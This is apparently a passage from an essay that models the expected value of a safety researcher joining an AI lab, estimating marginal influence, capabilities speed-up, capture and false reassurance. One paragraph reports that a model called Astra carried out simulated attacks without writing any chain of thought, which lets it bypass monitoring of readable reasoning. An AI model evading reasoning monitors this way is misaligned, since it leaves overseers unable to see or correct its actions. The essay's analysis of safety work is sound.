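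The 66 per cent of laboratory studies that recorded changes in practice is a poor estimate of $c$, because those studies had no comparison group. The estimate also needs a researcher's marginal influence, which can differ from the average. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* calculated an average by dividing a 10 per cent chance that alignment researchers avert disaster by the expected number of researchers. A commenter objected that 500 people would have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would. If 500 had an 8 per cent chance and 1,000 had a 10 per cent chance, for example, each of the second 500 would add 0.004 percentage points, well below the average of 0.01 for all 1,000.

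Within a team, too, a second safety researcher probably changes fewer decisions than the first, which favours early teams that have none. Some people think $c$ is close to zero everywhere. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that one more researcher won't substantially improve the odds. If $c$ is zero, the early placement is worth −0.2 and the late one −0.18, before accounting for $F$ and $O$.

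The history of readable reasoning shows that $d$ should measure whether the benefit lasts, since a rule can stay in place after it stops being useful. OpenAI largely kept its rule against grading the chain of thought, but the Financial Express reports that in some of Astra's successful simulated attacks, the model wrote no chain of thought and only used its tools. A researcher who had secured that rule in 2023 could say that the default had lasted, but it would have protected people less in 2026.

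The speed-up, $m$, is a little easier to estimate. Christiano guessed a few days for his own work at OpenAI, which is close to the early value of 0.1 months. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. It assumes that a team's pace grows as $R^\lambda$, where $R$ is its research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls $\lambda$ the stepping-on-toes parameter. When it is below 1, people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling the effort less than doubles the pace. A researcher who spends a fifth of their time for a year on ordinary engineering in a team of ten adds 2 per cent to its effort. With $\lambda = 0.5$, this saves the team about 0.12 months. In a team of sixty, it saves about 0.02 months, as in the late case.

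With $\lambda = 1$, the team of ten saves about 0.24 months, so the early placement would be worth almost nothing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) left $\lambda$ for future work but estimated how well research labour can substitute for computing power. Labour and computing power were strong substitutes in its baseline model, but strong complements in an alternative model that accounted for the growing demands of frontier-scale experiments. If the alternative is right, a team waiting for chips gains very little from another programmer, and $m$ could be far below 0.1.

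The harm per month, $h$, might even be negative. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of using a model of a given capability, which accumulates every month, from the danger of each step to a stronger model, which doesn't depend on speed. A speed-up therefore removes some months of exposure, but also some time for safety research. It does harm only if that research would have reduced the danger by more than the extra months of exposure would have increased it.

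In Gan's scenario, which relies on a forecasting group's judgements, a lab that devoted all its computing to safety research could halve the danger in 2.9 months. If the research were half as productive, this would take 5.8 months. Gan points out that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms.

The harm from the speed-up also depends on which month it removes. Christiano argues in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week did not do major harm, partly because so little work to reduce AI risk was being done each week in 2018. That is right if safety work grows in response to more capable models, because the lost week then comes from the early years, when little of that work was being done. If safety work grows steadily over time instead, the lost week comes at the end, when many more people would have been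 working on the problem.

$F$ is almost pure guesswork. A 1 per cent chance of persuading others to drop a precaution worth 30 units would cancel the early placement's remaining 0.3 units. The researcher is probably the best judge of $O$, because they know what else they would do. They give up a lot by taking a job if they would otherwise run a cheap test of hidden reasoning that nobody else has thought of.

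### What capture does to the estimate

Capture lowers $k$, because the researcher stops looking for problems the team considers naive, and lowers $c$, because they argue less hard about the ones they find. It raises $F$, because outsiders still trust someone whose judgement has moved towards the company's. It doesn't lower $m$, since a captured researcher may well do more ordinary engineering.

Suppose capture reduces the early researcher's $k$ from 0.5 to 0.4 and $c$ from 0.2 to 0.15, and adds 0.1 to $F$. The benefit falls from 0.5 to 0.3. After subtracting 0.2 for the speed-up and 0.1 for false reassurance, the net value is zero, even with no outside option to subtract. With the same proportional losses and the same $F$, the late placement would have a net value of about 0.16. Evidence on industry sponsorship in medicine makes the direction of these changes plausible, but can't be used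 to estimate their size.

Researchers can try to limit the financial part of capture. *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* describes a plan to remain financially comfortable both with quitting and with the company's equity losing value, but acknowledges "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A commenter asked why someone in that position should accept equity at all. Equity also gives a researcher a motive to fill in the formula generously, so it would help to have someone without a stake choose the inputs independently.

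### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that every change the researcher makes is an improvement. Collingridge's dilemma makes this doubtful early on, when nobody knows enough about the consequences. If the researcher is right three times in four, and a mistake does as much harm as a good change prevents, the early benefit halves to 0.25. After accounting for the speed-up, only 0.05 remains.

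Treating the chances as independent can also inflate the result. Suppose the researcher is equally likely to be joining either of two kinds of team. A well-funded team has a 35 per cent chance of success but only a 5 per cent chance of listening, and a small team has a 5 per cent chance of success and a 35 per cent chance of listening. Both averages are 20 per cent, as in the early case. But multiplying $w$ by $c$ for each team before averaging gives 0.0175 instead of 0.04, so the early benefit falls from 0.5 to about 0.22. The researcher should therefore estimate $k$, $c$ and $d$ for the cases in which the paradigm spreads.

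Effects on rival companies could raise or lower the total. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* notes that published safety work by one company may improve safety at all of them, which would raise $H$. But rivals can copy a published engineering improvement, or work faster because a competitor is ahead, and either would increase the harm from the speed-up.

A placement can also affect later ones. A researcher who joins early may still be there if the paradigm takes off, trusted by colleagues and familiar with the code. Using the inputs for a late placement, a second stint would be worth 0.61 once the paradigm had spread, or 0.21 after subtracting outside work worth 0.4. Since the paradigm has only a 20 per cent chance of spreading, this adds about 0.04 to the value of the early placement, too little to make up for its shortfall of 0.1. Trust built during the first stint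 could make the second worth more than this estimate. But if the team finds the researcher obstructive, it could be less willing to take another.
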